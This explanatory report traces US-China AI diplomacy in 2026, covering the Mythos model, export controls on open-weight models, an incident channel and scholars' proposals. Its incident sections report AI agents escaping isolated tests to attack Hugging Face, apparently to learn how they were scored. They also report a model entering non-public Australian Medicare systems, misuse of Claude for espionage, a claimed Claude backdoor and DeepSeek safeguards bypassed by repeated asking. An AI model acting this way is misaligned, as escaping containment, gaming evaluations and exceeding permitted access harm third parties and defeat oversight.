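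Gewirtz told ChinaTalk that the administration began to take AI safety more seriously in the month after Anthropic started briefing officials on Mythos. He said officials had come to see that the danger was no longer speculative. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) also called Mythos "apparently a gamechanger" for the administration.

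Geopolitechs offers two reasons, beyond fear for American banks, why U.S. officials turned to Beijing. Both depend on Chinese models being only months behind. If the United States restricted access to its most dangerous models and China did not, criminals could get equivalent models from China. Reviews before release would also slow American companies, so Washington would want Chinese companies to face similar delays. The second reason is more about competition than safety, and Chinese officials would probably notice that.

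In the weeks before the summit, the two governments quietly discussed a channel for AI talks. On 7 May, when a reporter asked about a Wall Street Journal story on possible AI talks, the Chinese foreign ministry said it had no information. Three days later, a senior American official said the White House wanted "a channel of communication" on AI but had not decided how formal it should be.

Formal talks with China on governing AI still had "almost no support" among US policymakers, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, told the Los Angeles Times. In April the White House had accused Chinese actors of copying American models on an industrial scale by training their own models on the outputs.

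### Reactions in China

Chinese state media were sceptical of Mythos at first but later wrote of its "unprecedented cyber-attack capabilities", according to the commentary *MAD problem*. Remler said many Chinese engineers were impressed "to the point of despair", and that some who were short of computing power had said they might never catch up. Such despair could lead a government to seek more chips just as easily as to seek guardrails.

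The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of the country's oldest foreign policy think tanks, published an essay on 13 May that cited Mythos as an example of how fast AI was advancing. The essay warned that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises, and argued that only China and the United States could lead the world towards effective rules. A day earlier, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warned that AI was giving non-state actors the ability to attack, and that one country might mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack by the other. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises both pieces and notes that such views do not represent official policy.

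Other Chinese specialists focused less on frontier dangers. The Geopolitechs article, whose author has taken part in unofficial talks with Americans, found that Chinese policymakers and companies still thought mainly about chip restrictions, registering models and controlling content. Some Chinese observers also suspected that Washington proposes guardrails when its technological lead is small and relies on pressure when its lead is large.

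### What each government announced

The summit took place from 13 to 15 May. After the first day, Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". He told Reuters that the United States would put its own practices and values into AI models and then "roll those out to the world". Trump said he and Xi had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails". Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) collects these remarks.

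On 19 May, the Chinese foreign ministry said the presidents had held constructive exchanges on AI and agreed to start a dialogue between their governments. It also said that the two major AI powers should work together on developing and governing the technology. The ministry did not specify the scope of the talks or adopt Bessent's protocol on non-state actors. As of May, both governments had confirmed only that they would hold a dialogue, and the protocol was an American proposal for it.

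The American version helped Bessent politically because it described a shared enemy and did not suggest that the United States would limit its own research. The Fudan University researchers thought it moved attention from military rivalry to a threat that both governments could acknowledge, but they also saw it as an American attempt to write the world's rules. By leaving the scope open, China kept the option of raising chips or the role of the United Nations and avoided promising anything about who could use Chinese models.

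Chips were less prominent at the summit than in Geneva, where, by American accounts, they had dominated. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said they were not a major topic. Trump first said they had not come up, then said they had. Bessent expected the AI talks to start within four to eight weeks, but the New York session came four months after the summit.

### Which government Mythos moved

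Mythos came before the agreement, so the timing is consistent with an effect on both governments, but the American position had to change more than the Chinese one. Within weeks, the Trump administration went from ridiculing AI safety to asking for talks, and its officials cited the new capability as a reason. Bessent told Fox Business that the previous month had brought "a step change in the power of one large language model".

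A change of personnel is another possible explanation. David Sacks, the White House official in charge of AI policy, finished his term in March and became an outside adviser. His departure may help explain why Bessent became the administration's main voice on AI, but not why Bessent was so concerned about one model and the banks. The summit gave both governments an occasion to announce something, and trade diplomacy gave them a working relationship, but neither had put AI safety on the agenda the year before.

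Beijing's position had to change less than Washington's. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea in autumn 2025, AI Safety in China described engagement on AI as possible. In January 2026, three months before Mythos, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences spoke at the World Economic Forum in Davos and called for a return to official AI talks. In February, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference. Neither spoke for the government, but McGuire, who distrusts Beijing's motives, also says it had wanted an AI dialogue for years.

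The evidence that Mythos frightened Beijing comes mostly from Americans. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that "shared alarm" in both capitals had prompted the discussions. Sullivan said of the Chinese leaders that "their level of urgency and their stake in it has gone up". Lizzi Lee's account of officials worrying about their exposed networks supports him. The Chinese think tank's essay of 13 May cites Mythos only as one example in a long argument about relations between the two countries. In September the state security minister used two American models to illustrate the danger of cyberattacks. This is better evidence of concern at a senior level, but it came four months after China had agreed to talk.

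Bessent credited the American lead, but a lead alone is not enough, since the United States was also ahead in 2024, when China conceded nothing in Geneva. A lead that suddenly looked larger might have had more effect, and this explanation fits Remler's description of Chinese engineers.

Mythos therefore explains why Washington asked for talks much better than why Beijing accepted. China's acceptance needs less explanation, because it gave up little by talking and had already agreed to talks once before. Mythos probably made the subject more urgent for Chinese officials, but nothing in their public statements in May shows that it made them more willing to accept a limit.

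Mythos could in principle have given the United States something to trade. China Books Review's *Before parity* proposed letting an agreed group of important Chinese firms use Mythos to check their own software, in exchange for Chinese restraint. Anthropic's engineers would run the tests, and a cap would limit the firms' use of the model. This would directly address the worry Lee described. But it would also show American engineers the weak points in important Chinese systems, and Beijing might fear that exposure more than Mythos. Neither government's account of the summit mentions such an exchange.

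### Why the protocol falls hardest on China

The same promise to keep powerful models away from non-state actors would affect American and Chinese companies very differently. Users reach closed American models through the developer's servers, so the developer can check who they are, watch for suspicious requests and block them. Anthropic was already doing with Mythos roughly what Bessent's protocol would require.

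Governments can also control access to closed models, which they could not do with open-weight models. On 12 June the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to RANE's *China Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026). A Shenzhen government trade bulletin reported that the department had withdrawn the order by early July.

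Leading Chinese developers such as Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai publish their models' weights. In *Why Washington fears China's open source AI*, Kyle Chan of Brookings describes open models as "overwhelmingly dominated" by Chinese companies. To keep a strong open model from terrorists or criminals, a developer has to act before publication. It can withhold the weights, delay their release until others have patched their software, or remove dangerous abilities from the model. Each option reduces what the developer gains by publishing.

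China gains considerably from releasing open-weight models. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* explains that open release brings Chinese start-ups attention, investors and talent. It also suits companies short of chips, because users can run the models on their own hardware. Beijing benefits because cheap, capable Chinese models put pressure on American companies' prices and win goodwill abroad. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* adds that they spread Chinese technical standards to developing countries.

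The safeguards on some Chinese models also give American negotiators reason for concern. MacCarthy and Schonander cite a test in which Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refused requests for help with bioweapons less reliably than American models did. In July the newsletter AI Under Heaven reported a British finding that users could get past DeepSeek's cybersecurity safeguards by asking again. Making the models refuse more reliably would help only until users removed those safeguards.

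At the time of the summit, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University was already warning against this use of AI security. She supported exchanges on cyberattacks and incidents, but said security should not become "an all-purpose justification" for restrictions, including those on open-source models. She also said China would not accept being "folded passively" into rules that the United States had defined. China's objection to talks on warhead numbers is similar.

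China has its own reasons to restrict dangerous open models, because criminals can use them against Chinese networks too. In October, the security company CrowdStrike reported that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. But China can deal with this danger through its own rules, at its own pace, without promising the United States anything.

### What China has done since May

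By early July, Chinese officials were talking to domestic companies about export restrictions or licences for advanced models, and RANE reported that Z.ai's GLM 5.2 was almost as good as Mythos at finding software flaws. On 16 July Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The next day Xi told the World AI Conference to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026).

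The Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks because the model had become better at finding security flaws than the company had planned. Z.ai reported that the model scored 84.5 on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws, slightly above Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (Cornelißen, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). It was weaker than both at turning flaws into working attacks.

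Z.ai publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying GLM-5.3, and used the time to review the model's security and alert organisations to flaws in their systems. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reported that, as far as a researcher at Concordia AI knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Such a delay gives defenders a head start, but it does not keep the model from non-state actors.

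On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the list of technologies that are banned from export or need an export licence. Comments were due by 15 November. In the meantime, companies must register any export of these technologies in advance, according to National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026).

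The draft would ban exports of AI that is highly capable of writing and running malicious code, evading defences, escaping test environments or copying itself, as Colville explains in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*. Frontier models in general would need a licence. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) sets out three thresholds, any one of which would be enough:

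- The developer used at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train the model. No Chinese model released by 20 October had reached this level, and the largest had used about a fifth as much.
- The model has at least two trillion parameters, which four Chinese models already had.
- The model ranks among the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, use or safety.

The Commerce Ministry justified the controls partly by the risk that "non-state actors or malicious entities" could misuse AI to attack critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). This closely matches Bessent's concern in May. But the ministry did not present the controls as implementing an understanding with Washington, and the controls also serve commercial purposes. ChinaTalk describes the export list as a collection of technologies that give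 China leverage over other countries, and the rules on frontier models as mainly a way to protect intellectual property.

The proposal also leaves much of China's open-weight strategy intact. It exempts technology that is already public and provides for automatic licences for open-source exports. ChinaTalk notes that this gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rules become final. In early November, China's internet regulator co-hosted a conference focused on open source. Thorbecke's *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* concludes that Beijing is making clear that it could cut off the supply of open models, but is not doing so.

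Developers have still become more cautious. On 24 October Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had removed cyber-related data from the model's training. It did not want to publish weights "that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The Business Times' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reported that the model scored 81% on the company's own test, compared with 90.5% for a version without the precautions. Nobody outside the company had verified the result. Even with the precautions, K3.1 Pro did better than its predecessor, and Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5* puts it only a few points below Mythos 5 on an important cyber benchmark.

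*Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, by Ding and Anderson, reports that in November Tencent removed cyber functions from its Hy4 model before release, and Alibaba released its newest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. It links these steps to the proposed ban. Alibaba may also have had a commercial motive, because a closed model is easier to charge for. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* found the same motive at Moonshot, where the marketing team wanted the revenue from closed models but the research team favoured open release.

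The export rules would give Beijing the legal means to stop a Chinese company from sending a dangerous model abroad, which it lacked in May. If China agreed to Bessent's protocol, its officials could use the licences to enforce it. How strictly they would do so is unclear, because "automatic" licences for open-source technology could be a real check or, as Colville puts it, little more than extra paperwork.

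## AI incidents and the agreements of September and November 2026

Claude Mythos alarmed American officials because of what it could do in tests. By the time Xi visited Washington in September 2026, AI models had also broken into real organisations, and Chinese and American officials were treating each other's AI products as security risks. Not all of this pushed the two governments towards talks. When one government blames the other for a hacking campaign, the accused government usually denies it. A claim that a foreign product has a hidden weakness leads companies to stop using it. A laboratory accident that causes an attack nobody ordered gives both governments a better reason to stay in touch.

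### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that hackers had used its model Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The hackers got into a few of them. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic attributed the attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group and estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the work.

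Chinese officials denied that their government was involved and said China opposes hacking, much as they had in response to earlier American accusations. Anthropic published little technical evidence, so outsiders had to take the attribution largely on trust.

The case gave neither government much reason to negotiate. Anthropic could cut the hackers off without Beijing's help by closing their accounts. The Chinese government had nothing to gain from discussing the campaign if it had ordered it, and if it had not, it would have had to search for the culprits based on an American company's claims. A promise not to use AI in such attacks would also be as hard to enforce as the 2015 promise on commercial theft.

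Official AI talks resumed about ten months after the campaign came to light, and the American officials who explained why they wanted the talks cited Mythos. Their response to Chinese misuse of AI has mostly been to call for keeping the American lead. After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, The Straits Times reported.

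### Agents that broke out of tests

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking abilities. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored.

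In another incident, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics during an internal exercise in June, according to EconoTimes. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* also mentions intrusions into American government websites and similar reports from other laboratories. Anthropic, for example, disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported.

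These accidents give China a direct interest in the safety of American laboratories. An agent that can enter an Australian government service by mistake could presumably enter a Chinese one. Chinese officials would then see an attack from American computers and have to decide quickly whether Washington had ordered it. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, warns in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that a government might mistake a technical failure for deliberate hostility and retaliate.

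Xiao adds that an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai reportedly helped to contain the agents at Hugging Face, and takes this as a sign of the importance of international cooperation. It is weak evidence for that, because the model was open and Hugging Face's defenders did not need permission from Z.ai or Beijing to use it. The incident is better evidence in the dispute over Bessent's protocol and open-weight models, since a published Chinese model was apparently useful in defending an American company.

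### The claimed backdoor in Claude

A backdoor is a hidden way into a system that bypasses its normal protections. In 2026 the China National Vulnerability Database announced it had found what it called a backdoor vulnerability in Claude, and Alibaba then banned its employees from using the model. Xiao reports the claim without endorsing it.

American officials have acted on similar suspicions. Xiao writes that the Trump administration restricted imports of advanced Chinese humanoid robots and internet-connected power inverters on cybersecurity grounds, and considered extra security reviews of Chinese AI models. Each measure may be reasonable on its own, but Xiao fears a cycle of retaliation that could undermine the AI dialogue.

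Suspicion of products can also weaken the case for cooperation. A Chinese company that has stopped using Claude has less reason to care how Anthropic tests the model. Officials could still use a communication line between the governments to report flaws privately before publishing them, and Xiao lists vulnerability notification among the subjects it might cover. But a government that finds a real flaw in a rival's model may prefer to tell only its own intelligence agencies.

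### A session inside the trade talks

The first official AI exchange since Geneva took place in New York on 20 September, during a round of trade negotiations. He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation. Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer represented the United States. Xinhua covered the AI part in one short sentence at the end of its report.

Four days later, China's Commerce Ministry called the discussion the "first dialogue" on AI under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The same round of talks covered tariff cuts, new councils on trade and investment, and an extension of an earlier trade arrangement. The ministry's spokesperson, He Yadong, did not say which AI risks the negotiators had discussed.

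*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site UDN, reports that the two teams discussed AI's potential risks and public benefits, agreed to set up a channel for major AI emergencies, and planned another round for the last quarter of the year. If this is right, trade negotiators had agreed on the incident channel before the presidents met. UDN does not name a source for this, but the order is plausible, since officials usually prepare what leaders announce.

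The setting suited both governments because an AI session that went badly would have drawn little attention next to the tariff talks. In Geneva, the two delegations had met about AI alone and had left without results.

### What the September summit created

Xi's visit to Washington ended on 26 September. The two governments announced that they would create a channel for AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, although analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating. The White House said the new AI dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

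*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump also said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership in AI. He could still accept the channel, as he did at about the same time, because it requires a government to pass on information about an incident but does not restrict what its companies build.

The military side of the September agreement has moved faster. A working group on crisis communications met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) describes talks in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November on avoiding unsafe encounters at sea and in the air. Serving officers took part, and senior commanders had started meeting again after a two-year freeze. But a memorandum on preventing accidents was progressing slowly because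 Trump administration officials disagreed about it. Neither government has announced a comparable working group for the AI channel.

### What counts as an incident

Neither government has said publicly which incidents it must report. EconoTimes reported that Bessent described the channel as a way for each government to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its own models. That description makes the country where the model comes from responsible for reporting, but leaves unclear how serious an incident must be and whether it must affect the other country.

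Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems on 16 July, but OpenAI did not realise that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended. Before then, the American government could hardly have told Beijing that an American model was involved. If the agents had attacked a Chinese company, the United States might have sent nothing through the channel during the days when Chinese officials most needed an explanation. Requiring early warnings based on incomplete evidence would solve this problem but produce false alarms.

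Other incidents would be harder to classify. The Medicare case involved an American model and an Australian victim, so Washington might see no reason to tell Beijing about it. The espionage campaign of 2025 also involved an American model. If Bessent's description is taken literally, American officials would call Beijing to report that Chinese state hackers had misused Claude. They probably would not, because a warning would reveal to the hackers what Anthropic and the intelligence agencies knew. A channel suits accidents much better than espionage, and the two governments could make it more useful by saying so.

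It is also unclear who would answer, since the trade officials who lead the dialogue could not identify a runaway agent themselves. Xiao suggests starting with named contact points in the relevant agencies and building a more formal crisis mechanism later. This would at least establish whom to call, but it would not guarantee an answer, as American officials found when they tried to reach the Chinese military in 2023.

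A useful warning would include what the agent was doing, how to recognise it and whether its developer had shut it down. The government receiving the warning would want to ask questions, and perhaps to check the answers. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries have no common understanding of how to respond, so one of them could still mistake a technical event for an attack. Kyle Chan of Brookings thought they might begin by exchanging limited, non-sensitive technical information, but warned that distrust could hinder even that.

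On 19 November, Veja was still reporting that the two governments would settle the details in the coming days.

### Bessent's agenda for the autumn

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue on 10 November, at a dinner of the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Besides the incident channel, he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

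In May he had spoken mainly of keeping models away from non-state actors, but he now gave more attention to accidents and misunderstandings between the governments. The summer's incidents are a likely reason, although he did not cite them in the published extracts. The change also made his proposals easier for China to accept, because exchanging testing methods would require the same of both countries.

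The Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner. According to ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), he called 2026 a milestone year for relations and said China wanted more cooperation in trade, technology and culture. In that account, he did not take up any of Bessent's proposals on AI.

Xiao had noticed the same reticence in September. Beijing had asked for technical discussions free of politics but had not published its own agenda, which left American officials to shape most of the proposals. Beijing may have been cautious, or Chinese ministries may not have agreed on what they wanted. The lack of a published agenda also lets Beijing accept the dialogue without accepting any particular proposal.

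### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. The Chinese foreign ministry's account named no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

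The table compares what each government has said since September.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue agreed in September | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", according to the White House | "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, according to the foreign ministry |
| Agenda for the next round | Testing before release, human judgment and incident alerts, according to Bessent | No specific areas of work |
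| Human control | A human must be involved in major military operations, according to Bessent | AI in general must stay under human control, according to Xinhua |
| International rules | Trump opposes any "globalist regulation" | Xi wants more communication and coordination to prevent risks |

The two accounts of human control do not contradict each other. Xi could have made a general remark that the Americans understood to include the military, or the presidents could have agreed on something that Beijing chose not to publish.

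Bessent's own wording is also inconsistent. He first told CNBC that people should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and then that no major operation should be launched without a human. The first version could cover the choice of a single target, while under the last, a general could approve an offensive and leave software to pick the targets. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander would have to approve each strike, and Udinmwen notes that the governments have not yet decided which operations count as major.

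Human approval can also become a formality. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI so that it can decide faster than its opponents. Without clear limits, he said, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

The Shenzhen understanding covers far more military activity than the nuclear pledge Biden and Xi made in Lima, but the Lima pledge has much stronger support because both governments published its wording.

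Despite its silence, China does discuss military AI. On 25 November, six days after the Shenzhen meeting, Wang Yi and the Dutch foreign minister issued a joint statement that supported stronger multilateral governance of military AI and a role for the United Nations, according to World Journal's *中荷外長會晤 願合作發展AI 加強軍事應用AI多邊治理*. In its 2025 white paper, China had also called for human control over weapon systems. Its diplomats are therefore willing to put general principles on military AI in writing, but may prefer to do so multilaterally. If China reached an understanding with Washington alone, American officials would be likely to give their own interpretation of it, as Bessent did within a day.

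### The promised November round and the meeting in Miami

UDN reported that both governments had confirmed 27 November for the next AI session, and that their teams had discussed its agenda and participants in person and online. Other outlets gave only the month. On 24 November, Abiri (2026) argued in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an article in the Chinese business publication Caixin, that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. The caption beside his article still dated the session to November.

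By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that the session had taken place. The two teams may have met quietly, as in New York, or the session may have been delayed. A short delay would not mean much in itself, since the dialogue agreed in May took four months to begin. But the November round was the two governments' first specific commitment on AI with a deadline, and without a public result, outsiders cannot tell whether they kept it.

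Attention had already moved to the Group of 20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. In July, *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) reported that American officials had cut back the summit's agenda and saw it as a setting for the two presidents to meet. Trump told Fox News that Xi would come, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). But Realitatea's *Trump spune că Putin a refuzat invitația* (2026) reported that on 4 December he told reporters only that China would be represented in some form, without saying by whom. A fourth meeting was therefore likely but not certain.

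### Whether the incidents changed what China did

The presidents agreed to open a dialogue two months before the break-in at Hugging Face, so the break-in cannot explain why China agreed to talk. It could explain why the dialogue produced an incident channel, because the timing fits and such a channel is meant for accidents of that kind. But the two governments had already discussed an emergency line for AI during Biden's presidency, so the incidents probably made an existing proposal more urgent and easier to defend at home.

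Chinese officials have cited AI incidents mainly in domestic guidance, such as TC260's September framework. In diplomacy, Xi and his ministers have spoken only of risks in general. The incidents have had a clearer effect on China's domestic rules than on what it offers Washington.

Trade explains the timing of the September and November announcements better. The tariff truce runs until 10 January 2027, and China's suspension of its export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November. New American chip restrictions had just put more strain on relations. In *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, Alicia Garcia Herrero of the investment bank Natixis told The Straits Times that "Trump is Xi's best option", because divisions within Trump's administration were driving the restrictions and Xi needed Trump's help to stop them.

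In that situation, both leaders benefited from agreements that required little of them. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Ng that the two governments might start with relatively easy subjects, by which he meant farm trade, to show results and build trust. He listed AI among the difficult subjects. Chips and limits on models certainly are difficult, but an unwritten principle about military operations and a hotline without a stated threshold are much easier. They let Trump claim an achievement and Xi appear responsible without either having to restrict his own country's companies.

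A warning sent through the channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding even if both presidents agreed to the channel mainly for the sake of a good summit. But because they may have had that motive, the agreement is poor evidence that China's conduct has changed. Better evidence would be a named Chinese office that answers alerts, a shared definition of a reportable incident, or a warning from Beijing about a Chinese model. Neither government had announced any of these by early December.

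A Chinese warning would be the most convincing, because the channel has so far required more of the United States. The best-known accidents of 2026 involved American models, so Washington would have made most of the calls. This may change as Chinese models improve, since Kimi K3 has already bypassed a British test environment. If a later Chinese model did the same and reached an American network, Chinese officials would have to either admit the failure to a rival or leave the Americans to guess who had attacked them.

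## What Chinese experts ask for and what former negotiators think feasible

Because Beijing has not published an agenda for the AI dialogue, the most detailed Chinese proposals come from scholars. Xiao Qian and Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University and Cai Cuihong of Fudan University set out terms in 2026. None of them speaks for the government, though AI Safety in China notes that such experts help shape the domestic debate.

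### The scholars' terms

In May, Xiao called a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic" and urged the two governments to work on narrow issues where both clearly face a risk. They could compare safety tests, for example, or rehearse their responses to an AI emergency.

In September Xiao gave priority to misuse by non-state actors as the best opportunity for early cooperation. She suggested that the governments identify protected kinds of critical infrastructure and explore voluntary lists of unacceptable cyber operations using AI. Such lists would also restrain the two governments' own hackers, so they go further than a promise to fight terrorists together. For malfunctioning AI systems, she proposed a technical working group that meets regularly to compare tests, incident reports and release practices. She thought child protection and AI's effects on jobs might be the least sensitive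 subjects.

Xiao's main condition was that governments avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before talks, which she wrote would then go better. She also wanted emergency contact points, and safe places for Chinese and American scientists to meet, online or in third countries.

Washington has not met the condition on timing, because it tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen summit. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times (2026), but Xi still met Trump and raised AI safety, so new restrictions need not stop the leaders from talking. They may do more damage to technical talks, where officials need to share information, but no official has blamed them for the lack of an announced AI session in November.

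Sun wants to build on the 2024 pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons by bringing in Britain, France and Russia and taking the principle to the United Nations. He also wants China and the United States to work out detailed rules for assessing and controlling the risks. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, so the two countries would have to agree which uses are unacceptable. Such an agreement would address the pledge's biggest gap, which is that it doesn't cover AI that detects attacks or recommends a response. It would also be much harder to negotiate than the pledge, because both militaries would have to discuss systems they keep secret.

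In an essay for Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, Sun wrote that the Geneva meeting made AI a standing item in official dialogue. This overstates the meeting's effect, since the two governments did not hold another session for more than two years.

Cai wants cooperation to follow three principles, which AI Safety in China summarises as reciprocity, bounded scope and openness. Under reciprocity, each country would share incident reports, methods for testing models and ways to detect deepfakes. Bounded scope would confine the talks to high-risk subjects such as cyberattacks, loss of control and nuclear command, and leave open-source models and scientific exchange alone. Openness means developing countries would help make the global rules.

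Cai (2026), in *Shared safety responsibility*, accepts that the United States still has an advantage in multiple fields. At least in those fields, China would probably learn more than the United States from an equal exchange of testing methods. Americans who worry about giving away technology may therefore see her version of reciprocity as unfavorable to the United States, even though both countries would have the same duties.

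### How the terms compare with Beijing's position

Chinese officials have used some of the same language in more general terms. In Shenzhen, Xi described the relationship as one based on "respect, fairness and reciprocity", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026), but he did not say what reciprocity would mean for AI. Cai's call for openness is closest to official policy, because the foreign ministry has long argued for a leading United Nations role. Beijing has not publicly endorsed Sun's nuclear rules or Xiao's lists of forbidden cyber operations. The incident channel agreed in September resembles Xiao's contact points, but it can't be credited to her because officials had discussed an emergency line before she wrote.

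State media have been both more welcoming and more suspicious. The party newspaper People's Daily called AI a "new frontier" for cooperation with the United States (Tian, 2026, *World does not want 'AI Iron Curtain', China's Communist Party mouthpiece says*). In June, People's Daily Online (2026) accused American institutions, companies and politicians of smearing China's AI industry even though the presidents had agreed to talk.

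*The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technology. In July, Xi called for human control of AI while opposing "overstretching the national security concept". Cai similarly objects to using AI security as a reason to restrict open-source models. Fear of containment therefore predicts what Chinese negotiators would refuse better than the scholars' lists predict what they would accept.

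Xiao criticises Beijing for failing to publish its objectives, so she is not simply repeating the official line. But she and Cai both published in English for foreign readers, and they may give Chinese ministries different advice. Terms that both countries use can also mislead. Kimmel points out that when Xi calls for "secure and controllable" AI, he may mean protecting users, or protecting Chinese technology and national security from foreign threats.

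### A poll of former officials and dialogue participants

Before the September summit, Kimmel asked two groups of experts which subjects the AI talks should cover. One group was seven former US officials who had taken part in official dialogues with China under Obama, Trump and Biden. The other was six people who took part in unofficial dialogues or worked on AI safety.

Each expert rated twelve topics from 1 to 5 on feasibility and value. Feasibility was the chance that official talks could make meaningful progress on a topic, and value was the topic's importance for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

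Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable but disagreed about whether it could work. The former officials rated only two topics above the midpoint for feasibility: nuclear risk and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The other group was more optimistic about nearly every topic and considered the topics more urgent.

Four topics led when Kimmel combined feasibility and value:

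- AI models that could help people create chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive threats
- biosecurity controls on models
- risks specific to non-state actors
- nuclear risk

Kimmel thinks the first three ranked highly because experts can discuss them technically and the two governments' interests generally align. But the former officials rated none of the three in the upper half of the feasibility scale, so the high ranking must come from high scores for value or from the other group's optimism about feasibility. The combined ranking is therefore a reasonable list of subjects to try, but a poor forecast of what governments will agree to.

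The poll is very small, and Kimmel recruited participants through his own professional contacts and referrals. If one person in a group of seven changed a score from 1 to 5, the group's average would rise by more than half a point. Former officials have also sat through many failed talks, while people who attend unofficial dialogues have reason to believe in them. No Chinese officials took part, so the poll shows what outsiders think Beijing might accept.

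China and the United States would both benefit from repairing open-source software, because they depend on much of the same code. But the best tools are hard to share. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander write for Brookings that Anthropic's programme for defensive use of Mythos grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. The two countries could still search for flaws with their own models and share what they found, if each trusted the other not to exploit the flaws before they were fixed.

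### Talks without a bargain

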